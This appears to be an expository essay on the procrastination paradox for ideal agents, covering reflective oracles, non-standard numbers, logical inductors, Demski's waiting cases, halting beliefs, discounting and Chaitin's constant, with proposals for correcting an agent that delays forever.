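Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to avoid the paradox. The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents that consult a reflective oracle. This is an ideal device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult it. Each agent must press a button if it is less than certain that a later agent will, and otherwise may do anything. If any agent were less than certain, it would press, which would make a press certain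 from that point on. The only consistent answer is that every agent is certain of a later press. But then no agent has to press, so it is possible that none does.

A commenter on that post found the paradox hard to take seriously because it needs an endless series of agents. In a finite universe, the last agent would have nobody to leave the task to. Someone replied that even in the infinite case, a person sees at once that pressing the button now is the only way to be sure it gets pressed. A theory that misses this does not describe how people reason about such cases.

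### Days that no counting reaches

A consistent theory can prove that a press will happen even if it never does. The extra numbers in Yudkowsky's theorem, which logicians call non-standard, explain how this is possible. *Integers can be infinite* gives a short proof that arithmetic cannot rule them out.

Peano arithmetic can be extended with a new constant a and the axioms a ≠ 0, a ≠ 1, a ≠ 2 and so on. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the extended theory. A proof of a contradiction would have finitely many steps, so it could use only finitely many of the new axioms, say those up to a ≠ 1,000. Replacing a with 1,001 throughout the proof would turn these axioms into facts that Peano arithmetic already proves, so Peano arithmetic alone would prove a contradiction. In any structure that satisfies the extended theory, a is larger than every ordinary number.

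If a structure contains numbers other than the ordinary ones, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the ordinary numbers, so we cannot use one to tell the agent that only ordinary days count. Zero is ordinary, and adding 1 to an ordinary number gives another. If a formula could express "ordinary", the axioms of induction would therefore imply that every number in the structure is ordinary, which is a contradiction.

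Now suppose the agent's program spends each day checking more proofs in Peano arithmetic and presses the button when it finds a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent never presses. We can take the agent's theory to be Peano arithmetic. For each ordinary t, the theory can prove "I don't press on day t", because the proof can trace the program's steps through that day. But it can't prove "I never press", by Gödel's theorem. Some truth assignments therefore make "I press on some day" true and every sentence "I press on day t" false. In these assignments, the press comes on a non-standard day.

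The deductive process never rules these assignments out, so the price of "I press on some day" can't fall to zero. The same is true of any sentence the theory can't refute, a result Garrabrant and colleagues call the non-dogmatism theorem.

### When delay brings nothing

Demski distinguishes two cases in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. In the simpler one, the agent gains nothing by waiting. Pressing the button today is worth 1, and waiting is worth the probability the agent assigns to "I press at some point". Demski says that any uncertainty then makes the agent press, and he considers this case solved.

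We can check this by supposing that the agent waits forever. A theory that proves only truths can't prove that the agent presses, so by the same theorem the price of a press can't settle at $1. If it settles at, say, 95 cents, the market's errors eventually become smaller than the remaining 5 cents, and from then on pressing looks better than waiting. The agent then presses, which contradicts the assumption.

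A logical inductor thus avoids the certainty that the reflective oracle required. The argument assumes that the theory proves no falsehoods. If the theory wrongly proved that the agent would press later, the price of a later press would go to $1 and the agent would have no reason to act. The agent must also price a press today correctly, which isn't guaranteed for an action it never takes. The argument also doesn't limit how long the agent waits before it presses, which may be a very long time if the early prices are bad.

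The argument still works if delay brings a small benefit. Suppose that pressing on day n is worth n/(n + 1) and never pressing is worth 0. Each day is worth more than the one before, so there is no best day. If the agent waited forever, the price of "I press at some point" would again settle below $1, say at 90 cents. Since u is at most 1 with a press and 0 without one, waiting would be worth at most 0.9. Pressing is worth 10/11, or about 0.909, on day 10, and more on every later day. So the agent would press after the prices had settled closely enough. If the price had settled at 99.9 cents, pressing would look better from day 1,000.

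Non-standard days do not change this result. If a truth assignment puts the press on a non-standard day N, the value N/(N + 1) is less than 1 by a smaller amount than any ordinary positive fraction. Garrabrant and colleagues define a variable's value by the ordinary fractions it reaches or exceeds, so u is exactly 1 in that assignment. For an agent that never presses, the expectation of u therefore converges to the price of a press, which is below 1.

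### When delay pays

In Demski's second case, the agent has something to gain by waiting and may put off pressing the button forever. Suppose a program is running next to the button. Pressing the button before the program halts is worth 0.5, pressing it afterward is worth 1, and never pressing it is worth 0. The program never halts, but the theory can't prove this, perhaps because the program is searching for a contradiction in the theory.

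Let H be the sentence "the program halts and I press afterward". Suppose its price is about 60 cents from the start and settles at 60. On every day, pressing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth at least 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent waits. The program runs forever, the agent never presses, and its utility is 0, although pressing on any day would have given it 0.5.

No trader exploits this market by betting against H. Suppose a trader correctly believes that the program never halts and sells a share of H for 60 cents every day. No share will ever pay out, but the proofs found so far never rule out every truth assignment in which H is true, and under such an assignment the trader loses 40 cents on each share. Its possible losses grow without limit, so its winnings don't count as exploitation. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader with a budget of $10 would have to stop after 25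 days, because its whole budget would be committed to covering possible losses on H, which is never settled.

Even if the price settled at 1 cent instead of 60, the agent could still wait forever when pressing early was worth only 0.005. Non-dogmatism can prevent the agent from pressing here by keeping the price of H above zero, although in the simpler case it made the agent press by keeping the price of a press below $1.

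Demski does not regard the agent as incoherent. It has examined its own decisions as well as it can and given a substantial probability to not procrastinating forever. He describes such reasoning as "necessarily fallible". His conclusion follows from the definitions, but the exploitability test gives little protection here, because the agent passes it while losing half a unit of utility that it could have taken at any time.

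### Beliefs about halting

A logical inductor can learn much about which programs halt, although no program can decide this in every case. Garrabrant and colleagues consider an infinite list of programs that an efficient algorithm can generate. If all of them halt, the inductor's day-n price for "the nth program halts" approaches $1 as n grows, even if the programs run for far longer than n days. If the theory proves, for each program, that it never halts, the price approaches $0.

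The programs that cause trouble are those that never halt although the theory can't prove it. The price of "this program halts" then stays above zero. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows,

P<sub>n</sub>("the program halts within f(n) steps") → 0 as n → ∞

Running the program for f(n) steps is enough to prove that it doesn't halt within that time, so every sentence denying a halt by step f(n) is a theorem. A second, efficient program can write these sentences down. By provability induction, the market therefore comes to assign them probabilities near 1 long before anyone could run the first program for that many steps.

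The agent in the last example prices H at 60 cents, but on a late enough day n it gives almost nothing to a halt within the next 2<sup>n</sup> steps, or within any other period it can calculate. In the limit, all of the 60 cents belongs to truth assignments in which the program halts on a non-standard day. The agent can't tell this, because some programs that do halt also run longer than anyone would think to wait, and Garrabrant and colleagues put both kinds in the same "don't hold your breath" category.

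An agent that cared about when it pressed would use these beliefs. Suppose that every reward loses 1 percent of its value for each day of delay. In today's terms, pressing now is worth 0.5, and pressing more than 100 days from now is worth at most 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. The probability that the agent assigns to the program halting within the next 100 days approaches zero. Eventually the best it can expect from waiting is about 0.495, the value of giving up on the program tomorrow, so it presses today.

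Discounting also helps agents that rely on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares describe an endless chain of sound theories in which an agent using one theory can trust the next about claims that something holds at every time t, where a computer can check each t separately. One such claim is that at every time t, the AI has not yet destroyed the world. A promise to press the button someday does not have this form, because no finite check could refute it. But a claim about a discounted total can have it, because after any number of days the remaining rewards can add only a known and shrinking amount.

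Even with a discount of 10 percent a day, waiting would always look better if the reward for pressing the button doubled each day, because the discounted reward would grow by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a day. A utility that never exceeds 1 avoids this. The more serious problem is that discounting makes utility continuous, which gives up the preference that the button example was meant to defend. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant who leaned toward continuous utility asked whether a wonderful civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died could be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks no finite time would be long enough can't accept discounting as a remedy.

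### A button pressed by a random program

The critic who reviewed Demski's post questioned instead whether the agent can calculate its expectations at all. Consider an agent that presses the button on day n if a program chosen by coin tosses halts after n steps. The probability that it ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute and which a logical inductor overestimates even in the limit.

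Daily updating doesn't remove the difficulty. Let Ω<sub>n</sub> be the chance of a press within the first n days. A computer can calculate it, because a program can read only finitely many coin tosses in n steps. After n days without a press, the chance of a later one is

(Ω − Ω<sub>n</sub>) / (1 − Ω<sub>n</sub>)

Anyone who could compute this chance could work backward to Ω, so no program can compute it either.

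A logical inductor offers an estimate instead. Suppose, to have some numbers, that Ω is 0.60 and the inductor's estimate of it has settled at 0.62:

| Chance of a press by day n | True chance of a later press | Chance based on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| 0.59 | 0.024 | 0.073 |
| 0.5999 | 0.0002 | 0.050 |

The true chance falls to zero as the days pass, but the estimated chance never falls below 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. If the agent could take a guaranteed reward of 0.04 at any time instead of waiting, it would therefore wait forever on a program that never halts. With a reward of 0.06, it would eventually stop.

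This partly answers the critic, who asked how often an agent can compute its expectations when its utility function is uncomputable. Even in the critic's own example, a logical inductor gives the agent a computable number to act on each day, and no efficient bettor can exploit those numbers. But the agent doesn't get the correct expectation. The size of its error depends on how the traders are weighted, and the agent can't calculate the error, since subtracting it from the estimate would give the uncomputable number Ω.

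The example also supports the critic's preference for computable utility functions. Distant days have little effect on a computable utility function, so a program can approximate expected utility whenever it can compute the probability of everything that might happen up to any given day. The difficulty with Ω arises only for uncomputable utility functions, which the critic doubted anyone needs. That doubt remains reasonable, although an agent with such a utility function could still act.

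### Correcting an agent that waits

Demski points out that people might object strongly if they built a system that waited forever, no matter how coherent its beliefs were. He therefore counts this as an alignment problem, a problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. He asks what feedback could prevent the mistake but leaves the answer for later work.

An adviser could add the sentence "the program never halts" to the deductive process's list. The price of H would then fall to zero, and the agent would press the button if it priced a press correctly. Reminding the agent each evening that it hasn't pressed wouldn't help, because the deductive process can already list that fact. But to add the sentence about halting, the adviser needs a reason from outside the agent's theory to believe it. For a program that searches for contradictions in Peano arithmetic, the adviser could appeal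 to ZFC, which proves that there are none. Moving the agent to ZFC wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could then wait forever on a search for contradictions in ZFC. And if the adviser is wrong and the program halts, the list will contain a contradiction.

The adviser could also set a deadline, such as "if I haven't pressed by day 1,000, then u < 0.1". The effect depends on which of the two constructions of u the agent uses. If u is an undefined constant, the agent learns from the remark that long waits are bad. It then has reason to press by day 1,000, but it loses out if the program would have halted on day 1,001. If u is a formula that already gives 1 to any press after the program halts, the remark is an unchecked factual claim that no such press will happen after day 1,000, and it can't change what the agent values.

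Demski's later work considers how an agent can trust the decisions it makes at other moments. In *Understanding Trust*, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. This kind of stability wouldn't make the waiting agent press, because by its own prices waiting is the better choice every day, so it has no motive to change how it decides.
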